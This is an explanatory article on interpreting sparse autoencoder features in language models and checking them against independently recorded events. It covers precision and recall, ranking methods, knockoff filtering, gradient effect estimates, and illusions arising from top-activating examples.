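# Interpreting sparse autoencoder features and checking them against real events

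## What a feature is and what it means to match an event

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into readable parts called features. An SAE has thousands of features, and each one switches on for only some pieces of text. One might respond to Arabic script, another to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another to mistakes in computer code. Researchers don't choose the features in advance, so they work out afterwards what each one responds to, mostly by reading the text that activates it most strongly, and then write a short description.

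The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers use feature descriptions to explain what a model represents about its input, search large collections of text, and look for signs of unwanted behaviour. These uses all depend on accurate descriptions. One way to check a description is to compare the feature with something people can verify independently, such as a message sent twice, a position on a game board, or a program that crashed.

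### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers. Any number or list of numbers that a network computes internally while processing an input is called an activation. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number.

Interpreting a model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small, single-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A reader learns very little from knowing that this neuron is active.

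The usual explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which the network stores more distinct things than it has neurons, so the things share neurons. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a simple example in which neurons 1 and 2 together stand for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread. Neuron 1 is active for both cats and chairs, but each pair stands for only one thing. The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of neurons. Four neurons make six pairs, and a thousand make 499,500.

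Things that share neurons can interfere with each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a network stores two things in one number. One raises the number by one and the other lowers it by one, so +1 or −1 shows which is present. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the number is zero. If each appears independently on one token in a hundred, both appear together on one token in ten thousand. Superposition therefore causes little interference as long as the stored things are rare, and an SAE relies on the same rarity to separate them.

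Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Mixed neurons could have other causes. A network might store two things in perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the same two neurons. Both neurons then respond to both things, though the directions don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues also give a toy case with one neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one context and 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors a mixed neuron even without superposition.

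Some of the mixing may arise simply because one word can have several senses. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, compared neurons' responses to one word in two senses ("bank" for a lender and for a riverside) with their responses to two words that share a meaning. The responses consistently overlapped more when the word was shared than when the meaning was, in models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Between 18% and 36% of the SAE features they examined also blended senses, so moving from neurons to features does not by itself separate the senses.

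### How an SAE works

An SAE looks for directions in the space of activations instead of looking at neurons one at a time. Take the activations for one token as a list x of n numbers. The SAE's encoder turns x into a much longer list f, of M numbers, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

E and D are tables of weights, and b and c are lists of constants. Training determines the values of all four. Each of the M entries in f is the strength of one feature on that token. The feature's direction is the matching column of D, a list of n numbers like x. The decoder rebuilds x by scaling each feature's direction by its strength and adding up the results.

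The function σ removes weak and negative values. In the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released for Google's open Gemma 3 models, σ keeps values above a feature's own threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. A feature fires on a token when its strength there is above zero, or above a higher threshold if an author states one.

Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity small, on average, over a very large number of tokens:

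L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The left-hand term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The right-hand term counts the features that fire, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Without that penalty, an SAE with far more features than x has numbers could copy x, and its features would be useless. McDougall and colleagues mainly use a variant that penalises departures from a target count. Earlier SAEs, including those trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), penalised the sum of the strengths instead. That penalty is easier to optimise, but it tends to shrink a feature's strength even where the feature is clearly present. Top-k SAEs keep the k largest values on each token and set the rest to zero.

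*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size of an SAE as 16,384 to 262,144 features, with fewer than 1% of them usually active on an input. The Gemma Scope 2 SAEs have from about 16,000 to a million features and were trained to have between 10 and 150 active at once. If 100 of 262,144 features are active, that is about 0.04%. Google's model card for *gemma scope 2 4b it* recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 features, with 30 to 60 active, for most tasks. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features and found fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features could miss up to 35% of it. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

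The loss L trains an SAE to reconstruct activations from a few features. We hope those features will also make sense to people, and they often do, but L does not measure this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the method finds a sparse basis that minimises reconstruction error on its training data, which does not establish that the features are a unique set of concepts.

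The word "feature" has two senses in the literature. Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and also causally affects it. In the narrower sense, a feature is one unit of an SAE, with a direction and, on each token, a strength, and it might not stand for any concept. McDougall and colleagues call these units "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model may or may not hold.

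### The feature, its label and the event

Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that they named "code error". It fired almost continuously once a Python program contained a variable misspelled as "rihgt". It also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero, and on invalid input to functions, but not on typos in English prose.

The feature in this case is a unit of the SAE with a fixed set of weights, and we can compute whether it fires on a given token. The label, "code error", is someone's summary of what the feature seems to respond to. The event is an actual error in a program. Whether the program has an error doesn't depend on the feature, and a programmer can often confirm the error by running the program.

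A feature's label is only a description of the feature, and it can be wrong. For most features, a language model writes the label from a small sample. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a procedure that shows the model ten phrases on which the feature fires and ten on which it does not, so the label is based on only twenty phrases. Kim and colleagues note that there is no correct answer to compare a label with, and that different label-writing models often contradict each other about the same feature. Astral Codex Ten recounts how a feature that researchers took to mean "God" turned out to fire on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on unrelated text.

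People have to be able to identify the event without looking at the feature. If someone decides what counts as a "code error" by seeing where the feature fires, the two will match by definition, so the match is no evidence that the feature detects code errors.

A feature matches an event to the degree that, in a stated body of text, it fires where the event occurs and not elsewhere. The feature's label can help us choose which event to test. Features and events need not match one to one. Templeton and colleagues did not claim that their feature covers all errors in code, and they suspected that many other features respond to different kinds of error.

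### Three claims of rising strength

When a feature matches an event well, one could make three claims, each stronger than the last. The firing claim is that the feature fires when the event is in the input. The representation claim is that the network itself carries the information that the event has occurred, and not merely some surface cue that tends to come with it. The contribution claim is that the feature helps produce something the model does.

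A feature can fire on an event without representing it, which is easy to overlook. For example, a feature that responds to the written word "bank" would match the event "the text mentions a lender" very well in financial news but badly in texts about rivers. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about refusal. If a model's activations at some layer predict whether it will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but the model does not necessarily represent refusal there. An earlier layer may encode some other property of the request that affects both the activations and the refusal.

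An SAE can also lack features for information the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE.

Authors disagree about what shows that a model represents a concept. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, adopt a definition under which part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is in the input and manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. Under this definition, evidence that a feature fires on a concept is never enough, because a causal test is also needed. Shi and colleagues accept much weaker evidence. They grade claims about features on six levels, and at the lowest, a property counts as represented if the activations predict it better than a guess that ignores them. The dispute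 is partly about the word "represents", but it means that two papers can make the same claim when one has shown a correlation and the other an intervention. Readers therefore need to check which test each paper used.

The claim that a feature contributed to an event always needs an intervention, such as ablation (removing the feature from the network's activity) or steering (adding to it). Bricken and colleagues explain that evidence of when a feature fires is not enough, because an SAE learns from activations alone and its features could reflect structure in the text that is irrelevant to how the network functions. After showing what the code-error feature fired on, Templeton and colleagues ran separate experiments on its effects. When they forced it to a high value on a bug-free program, the model produced a false error message.

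Good evidence about when features fire doesn't reliably identify the ones that matter, either. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined GPT-2, an older and smaller language model, on a task where it must work out which person named in a sentence receives something. The features that responded most selectively to the relevant names did not have the largest causal effects.

Even an accurate feature label can mislead. Templeton and colleagues found features for lying and deception, and cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A deception feature that fires while a model summarises a spy novel may be correctly labelled, even though the model isn't deceiving anyone.

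### Reading text that another model wrote

The SAE can also belong to a different model from the one under study. Anyone can feed a finished text, written by a person or a model, to a model that has an SAE and record which features fire. Jiang and colleagues call the model that processes the text the reader model. Theirs was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE of 65,536 features. They used it to compare Grok-4's answers with those of nine other models, and found that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in questions more often.

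Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and sometimes betray one another. They then ran the transcripts through Gemma 3 27B with an SAE of about 262,000 features. They counted only the features that fired on the player's own output, leaving out its instructions and the messages from the game.

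In a study where Gemma reads transcripts written by Qwen, the features describe the text as Gemma processes it. Firing claims still apply, since a feature can fire when the transcript contains a threat, and anyone can check whether the threat is there. A representation claim would be about Gemma, not Qwen. The method cannot support a contribution claim about Qwen, because removing a feature from Gemma's activity cannot change words that Qwen has already written. The method is convenient, though, because it needs no access to the writer model's internals and one SAE can be used for any number of writers.

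### Precision and recall

Two numbers measure how well a feature's firings coincide with an event. In a hypothetical text of 1,000,000 tokens, the event falls on 1,000 tokens according to an event record, a list of when the event occurred that someone compiled independently of the SAE. The feature fires on 2,000 tokens, including 800 of the event tokens.

| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
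| Feature fires | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Feature does not fire | 200 | 997,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of the feature's firings that fall on the event, here 800 out of 2,000, or 40%. The other 60% would be false alarms if someone used the feature to detect the event. Recall is the share of event tokens on which the feature fires, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.

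Whether 40% precision is good depends on how rare the event is. A feature that fired at random would have a precision of about 0.1%, so this one does about 400 times better than chance. Accuracy over all tokens is useless here, because this feature scores 99.86% and a feature that never fired would score 99.9%.

Many papers call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity". Bricken and colleagues, for example, call a feature specific if the context is usually present when the feature is on, and sensitive if the feature is usually on when the context is present. In medical statistics, however, specificity is the share of non-events for which a test is negative. In the table, that is 997,800 out of 999,000, or 99.88%. The same feature can therefore have a specificity of 40% or nearly 100%, depending on the definition.

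Precision and recall both depend on the unit of counting and the threshold for firing. Jiang and colleagues take a feature's highest strength anywhere in a document as its strength for the whole document, so one correct firing among several stray ones is enough to mark the document correctly. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which is easy to identify because it has its own set of characters. Arabic made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 25% among the feature's weakest firings and 98% among those with a strength above 5. A stricter threshold would therefore raise precision, but it would lower recall by missing Arabic text on which the feature fires only weakly.

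Recall is usually harder to estimate than precision. One can estimate precision by collecting the feature's firings and checking each one, but estimating recall requires events that were found without using those firings. Templeton and colleagues scored precision for several features but reported more difficulty with recall, because they had no unbiased way to produce text about a given concept.

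## Choosing which features to inspect

Reading all 16,384 features of a small SAE at one minute each would take 273 hours. In practice, people read the few dozen that a search or ranking returns, so what they find depends heavily on the ranking rule.

### What a dashboard shows

Neuronpedia, an open-source website by the engineer Johnny Lin, lets anyone search 50 million features and other directions from open models. Each feature has a dashboard, a page with its examples, label and statistics. *Announcing Neuronpedia* traces the format to Anthropic. Neuronpedia uses software by Callum McDougall that reproduces Anthropic's dashboards.

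Neuronpedia labels feature 891 in one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, "terms related to density and its properties in various contexts". GPT-4o mini wrote the label. The feature's page also lists the tokens that the feature makes the model more likely to produce next, led by "ρ", "rho" and "density", and the tokens it makes less likely, such as "radium" and "WebServlet". The first list suggests a link to ρ, the symbol physicists use for density, which the label leaves out. The second list has no obvious theme. The page also gives the feature's own density, meaning the share of tokens on which it fires, as 0.090%. Neuronpedia's sample for this SAE has 36,864 passages of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million tokens, so the feature would fire about 4,200 times in it.

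A dashboard usually shows the strongest of those firings, called the top-activating examples. According to Neuronpedia's documentation page *SAE Features*, users can also vote on labels, write their own, and type in any text to see whether the feature fires. The text box is there because top-activating examples can be misleading, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*.

Someone who knows a feature's number can look it up directly. Others can follow a shared list, search the labels, run a text through the model to see which features activate, or open a random feature. Random features rarely help with a specific question, but only a random sample is representative of what an SAE contains.

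### Strength on a chosen token

Neuronpedia runs a text through the model and lists the features that fire on it, strongest first. Its documentation uses a sentence about Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations* as an example. When the user selects the title and searches again, the first result is a feature that fires on "Great". The strongest feature on a token may describe little more than the token, and any feature for Dickens or for novels would be further down the list.

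Strengths also have no common scale across features. A strength of 5 may be the highest one feature ever reaches but weak for another, so sorting by strength favours features whose values are generally large. The token that marks the beginning of a text causes the most trouble. Lin (2025) explains in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* that strengths on it can be high enough to obscure the other results, so a newer search on Neuronpedia lets users hide that token.

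That newer search ranks features by how many tokens they fire on in the text. For a passage about Magna Carta, the top feature fired on 14 tokens and had a label about historical references. This ranking is good for finding the theme of a passage, but it puts a feature that fires only once near the bottom, even if it fires on the one word that matters.

The search can also hide features that fire very often, but this filter can remove the feature the user wants. Lin had to loosen it to find a feature for words that start with "z", because such a general feature fires in far more texts than one for "zebra". The feature Lin found fired on all 427 words in a Scrabble list. The list contained only words beginning with "z", so the test could not show how often the feature fires on other words.

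### Difference between two datasets

To find out how two collections of text differ, Jiang and colleagues calculate the share of documents in each collection on which a feature fires, subtract one share from the other, and look at the features with the largest differences. They tested this on collections with known differences, including film descriptions sorted by genre. On real model outputs, they report finding bigger differences at lower cost than with two methods that only prompt a language model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion about SAEs.

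Ranking features by the change in the share of documents they fire on, measured by subtraction, puts rare features low on the list. A feature that goes from 50% of documents to 55% ranks above one that goes from 0.1% to 1%, although the second has become ten times as common. Ranking by ratio would reverse that order and move features that fire on only a handful of documents up the list.

A more serious problem is that two collections usually differ in several ways at once. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text. They scored each feature by the gap between its average strengths in the two collections, divided by the standard deviation, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. Then they inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly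 activated each feature into the web text. This alone raised the strength of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

Those percentages are somewhat generous because they include small effects, which account for 16 of the 45 features in the lowest case, and because the researchers classified each feature by whichever way of inserting tokens had the strongest effect. The researchers then had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, study 248 of the features that passed this test. For each feature, it wrote counterexamples, including text without reasoning that made the feature fire and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

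Ma and colleagues accept that a feature could fail this strict standard even if it responds to some aspect of reasoning as well as to wording. Two other ways of scoring the difference gave similar results, so a better formula probably won't fix the problem. It would help more to compare collections that use the same phrases and differ only in whether they contain reasoning.

### Correlation with an outcome

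When each document has an outcome, such as a score or a failure, researchers can rank features by how closely they follow it, as Yan and colleagues did with training step in their Diplomacy study. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that applies this idea to text classifiers. The example model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and the SAE has 6,144 features.

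In SAEfarer, the user picks a predicted category and a true one. With "Business" and "Sci/Tech", the tool ranks features by the share of the articles they fire on that the model called Business when the right answer was Sci/Tech. The user can also set either category to "any" or "different", and "any" with "different" ranks features by the model's overall error rate on the articles where each feature fires. This quickly finds features that accompany mistakes, but it also favours features that rarely fire, since a feature that fires on only two articles, both misclassified, has an error rate of 100%. SAEfarer shows how often each feature fires next to its error rate, so a careful user can spot these cases.

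Sometimes the outcome is a moment within a task. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) studies models that control robots, and ranks features highly if their strength spikes, or steps up or down, at recurring events such as a gripper opening. The study compares this ranking with three alternatives: average strength near the events, average strength over the whole task, and a random choice among features that fire at all. More studies should include the random choice, because without it we can't tell whether a ranking is better than chance.

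### False hits and knockoffs

With thousands of features, some will correlate with any outcome by chance. Suppose we test 16,384 features against an outcome and keep those with p below 0.05. Even if none is related to the outcome, we should expect about 819 hits (0.05 × 16,384). If 100 features are related to it and we find them all, about 814 of our 914 hits (89%) will be false. An SAE with 262,144 features would give about 13,100 false hits at the same threshold.

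One remedy is a much stricter threshold. Dividing 0.05 by 16,384 gives about 0.000003, which makes even one false hit unlikely but discards many real features. Another remedy is to accept some false hits but limit their expected share of the list, called the false discovery rate. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have no connection to the outcome.

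The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked positive or negative. The SAE had 32,768 features, and Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average strength.

1. For each of the 512 features, generate a knockoff, a column of made-up strengths that has the same correlations with the other features as the real one. The procedure never looks at whether the reviews are positive or negative.
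2. Train one classifier to predict whether a sentence is positive from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero.
3. Give each feature a score W, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Find the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) ÷ (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and keep the features with W ≥ t.

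The last step works because a feature unrelated to the outcome is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are due to chance.

The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. This means that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11) ÷ 129 is about 0.093 and a twelfth would raise the ratio above 0.1.

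Enkhbayar's results support the paper's conclusion that about a quarter of the features carry information about sentiment, but not its conclusion that the rest are noise. The method limits false positives but not misses. It also tests whether a feature adds anything once the others are known, so it can reject a feature that tracks sentiment well if a similar feature carries the same information. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative scores as a sign of misleading features, but chance alone would produce negative scores, and the method relies on this.

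The 10% is also an average over many repetitions of the procedure, so this list could contain a higher share of false hits. The guarantee depends on knockoffs that match the real distribution of feature strengths, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell curve, while most SAE features are exactly zero on most tokens. The study used one random seed and reports the classifier's accuracy, 77.4%, only on its training sentences. The first cut kept 1.6% of the SAE's features, favouring those that are strong or fire often. The third-best feature in the final list fired on only 5.2% of the inputs, so the cut may well have removed other useful features that fire rarely.

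Knockoffs guard against selecting features by chance. They would not have ruled out the reasoning features, because those did differ between the two collections, though for the wrong reason.

### Estimated effect on the output

All the rules so far use only the pattern of firing. If the aim is to change what the model does, we can rank features by what happens to the output when we remove or strengthen them. Trying this for every feature is slow, but there is a cheap estimate. For a feature with direction d and strength f_t on token t, the effect of removing it is roughly

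effect ≈ −Σ_t f_t (d · g_t)

where g_t is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes as the activations on token t change. One backward pass through the network, the calculation used in training, gives the gradients for a whole prompt.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared this gradient estimate with rankings based on firing patterns. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method had ranked 39 features for the task. Removing the top one barely changed the probability, and removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, but those results are consistent with it. Across four models, the gradient estimate put the feature with the largest measured steering effect first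 in 16 of 28 comparisons. The statistical method did so in 3, and the weights of a simple predictor did so in 1.

If two activations always have the same value on ordinary prompts and the output depends only on the second, both correlate perfectly with the output, but changing the first does nothing. Those prompts therefore can't show which activation affects the output. Token position also matters. The simple predictor in the study read only the last token, so it predicted no effect from a feature that fired only on earlier ones. In three of the models, about a third of the feature and task pairs had a real estimated effect that the predictor put at roughly zero.

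Research on steering suggests the same conclusion. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features by whether their effect on the output matched the tokens they should promote. Steering improved when they dropped the low-scoring features. As a control, they dropped the same number at random. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features with the top statistical scores was consistently suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks.

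The gradient estimate is accurate only for modest changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed strength, the measured effect differed from the estimate by more than half its size for most features. The rule also gives a low rank to any feature that reliably tracks an event but does not affect the chosen output. This is a serious problem when a reader model processes text that another model wrote, because the reader's own predictions are irrelevant.

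### When the largest effects are artefacts

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that measuring effects by removing features also has a problem. Many language models have a few very large activations that barely depend on the input. These can be so large that 70% to 99.9% of the variation in a middle layer lies along a single direction, the first principal component. The SAE has to reconstruct that component, and it can do so in many ways.

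Suppose the component is an arrow of length 10 pointing east. One feature pointing east with strength 10 rebuilds it. So do two features pointing north-east and south-east with strength 7.07 each, because their northward and southward parts cancel. Removing one of the pair leaves the rebuilt activation 5 short to the east and 5 off to the north or south. This does large damage to the model's predictions, so the feature looks important, though it may not correspond to anything in the text.

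An SAE's random seed, which sets its starting weights, affects which of these solutions it finds. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten models with different seeds and counted a feature as recurring if another run had one with nearly the same direction. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage did not recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Many SAE features change with the seed, but those ranked highest by damage were especially unstable. The features that rebuild the component made up only about 1% of those in use. Removing only the parts of the top features that pointed away from the component reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models, as the cancellation account predicts.

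The problem also depends on the training penalty. In the example, the pair has a total strength of 14.1 and the single feature has a strength of 10, so a penalty on the sum of strengths favours the single feature. SAEs trained with that older penalty did not have the problem, but top-k SAEs, which limit only the number of active features, did.

Delisle and Tan propose two repairs. One is to remove the component before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The other, which needs no retraining, drops from the ranking any feature whose squared cosine similarity with the component is 0.01 or more. This removes at most 4% of the features in use and brings the share to 77.5–96%.

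Some models don't need the repair. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features recurred without it. Recurrence also depends on how a feature is removed. In GPT-2, 83% of the top 50 recurred before any repair when the researchers replaced a feature's strength with another of its own nonzero values instead of zero. Features that don't recur with a new seed are poor choices for close reading, though those that do may still be hard to interpret.

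### Label search and ratings of interest

Searching labels is the easiest way to start for someone who already has a concept in mind. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, built a tool that uses Neuronpedia's search to find features for a list of concepts. The search turns the concept and each label into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and by default the tool keeps features whose labels have a similarity to the concept above 0.5. A search for "fox" kept returning features about Fox News.

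A label search only checks the descriptions of features, so it misses a feature with a wrong or vague label, however well that feature fits the concept. Yan, Liu and colleagues call this dependence on automatic labels the key limitation of their approach. Browsing a two-dimensional map of the features isn't a reliable substitute, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can separate similar features and put unrelated ones side by side.

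Researchers can also use a language model to choose which features to inspect. In the Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues had one rate each candidate from 1 to 5 on "interestingness", meaning how much the concept would help someone understand the agent's behaviour, especially strategy and dealings between players. They dropped everything below 3. This filter favours features that sound strategic, such as those for threats or alliances, and could easily discard dull ones. Yet the earliest sign that one of their training runs was failing came from a feature about correctly using the tool that ends a phase of the game. Interestingness is also a poor guide to usefulness, since some features that looked interesting made people worse at telling early transcripts from late ones.

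### Does the ranking change what people conclude?

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini tested SAEfarer with five PhD students who work on interpretability. Each student had a two-hour video call, which included 30 minutes to explore the news model freely and an interview afterwards. The students generally found the rankings helpful and clear, but how to rank features by error rate wasn't obvious to them. Several wanted to see whole articles because they couldn't tell from a short snippet whether the model or the "correct" answer was wrong. The pilot tested usability, and all the students had the same rankings, so it doesn't show whether a different order would have led them to different conclusions.

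No published experiment seems to have directly tested the effect of order. In the Diplomacy study, the three expert raters saw hypotheses in random order, which keeps order from biasing the ratings but doesn't measure its effect.

A ranking changes which features people open, and it may also change how they read the same feature, if a place at the top makes them more willing to believe its label. An experiment would have to separate these effects. To measure the second, one could show people the same dashboard, ranked at random as number 1 or number 40, and ask them to describe the feature and predict whether it fires on new text. One could then check their predictions against the feature's actual firings. Placing a few randomly chosen features near the top would show how often people find meaning in a feature only because of its position.

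The experiment would also need far more than five people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct predictions at the usual 5% significance level, it would need about 350 independent judgements in each condition. Judgements from the same person are not independent, so the number needed would be higher if each person made several.

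## Reading the top-activating examples

After choosing a feature, a researcher usually starts by reading its top-activating examples. These show the feature most clearly, but they are not representative of its activations as a whole.

The feature described earlier fired on 2,000 tokens, 800 of them on the event. Suppose the event is someone sending the same message twice, and the other 1,200 firings fall on stock phrases that happen to recur, such as "kind regards". If we sort the firings from strongest to weakest and divide them into ten groups of 200, the groups might contain 196, 170, 140, 100, 70, 50, 30, 20, 14 and 10 firings on duplicate messages. The 20 strongest firings could easily all be on duplicates.

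| Firings counted | Number | On the event | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2% |
| Strongest tenth | 200 | 196 | 98% | 20% |
| Strongest three tenths | 600 | 506 | 84% | 51% |
| Strongest half | 1,000 | 676 | 68% | 68% |
| All | 2,000 | 800 | 40% | 80% |

Someone who reads only the top 20 examples would think the feature detects duplicate messages perfectly. A random sample of 20 firings would contain about 8 duplicates, and the chance that all 20 would be duplicates is about one in 90 million. These numbers are invented, but the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues studied was also far less precise among its weakest firings than among its strong ones.

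The label "duplicate message" is accurate for the strongest tenth of the firings. A detector that used just those firings would be precise but would find only a fifth of the events. The label needs to include the activation strength above which it is accurate, which a reader can't determine from the top 20 examples.

### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Top examples also depend on the text searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with neurons in BERT, a Google language model, before SAEs became the usual tool. For each sentence, they took the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer computes for a special token representing the whole sentence, and treated each number as a neuron.

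"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" describes running 624,712 sentences through BERT from four collections: questions from Quora, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For one neuron at a time, the researchers sorted a collection's sentences by how strongly they activated it and read the top ten.

The top sentences for neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each dataset, and any one of these patterns alone would have supported a confident label. On Quora, the sentences were questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the question-answering passages, they began with dates and reported events, such as Everton's talks about a new stadium in June 2006. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

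To see how common this was, pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets from neurons and in 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. When annotators saw a pattern, it covered only about seven of the ten sentences on average.

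Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets of examples for random directions, slightly more than for neurons. Finding a pattern in the top ten examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or any other direction is a meaningful unit of the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow range of English. A simple classifier could usually tell from BERT's activations which collection a sentence came from, so the top sentences from different collections lie in different regions of activation space.

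The second cause is that BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they show a pattern whether or not the direction means anything. To test this, they compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions that annotators found meaningful (0.026 on a measure of overlap, against 0.010 for the others). The difference was clear across all four collections combined but fell short of the usual significance threshold in each of the two Wikipedia collections alone.

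The third cause is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions, and another recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions.

Some directions had a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased. This pattern held for 27% of word and neuron pairs in the novels, but only 1.9% showed it in all four collections. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would show it in a single collection, and far fewer in all four. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

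SAE features are partly protected from being misread because they are zero on most text. A neuron has ten top-activating examples in any collection of text, but a feature that never fires in a collection has none. A feature that fires in several collections can still seem to represent something different in each.

### Were the mixed neurons misread?

Bolukbasi and colleagues worried that people find meanings too easily. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that interpretability researchers, himself included, had also made the opposite mistake by giving up on neurons too soon.

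The most famous mixed neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These responses are better evidence than the cats and cars alone. Almost any two things have something in common, but a rule about pointed shapes could have failed on the dobermann or the snail. Another neuron, in a language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words with "pr" in them.

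Cammarata thinks most remaining cases arise because a neuron's meaning spreads to related things during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. Each neuron has two poles, its positive and negative activations. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

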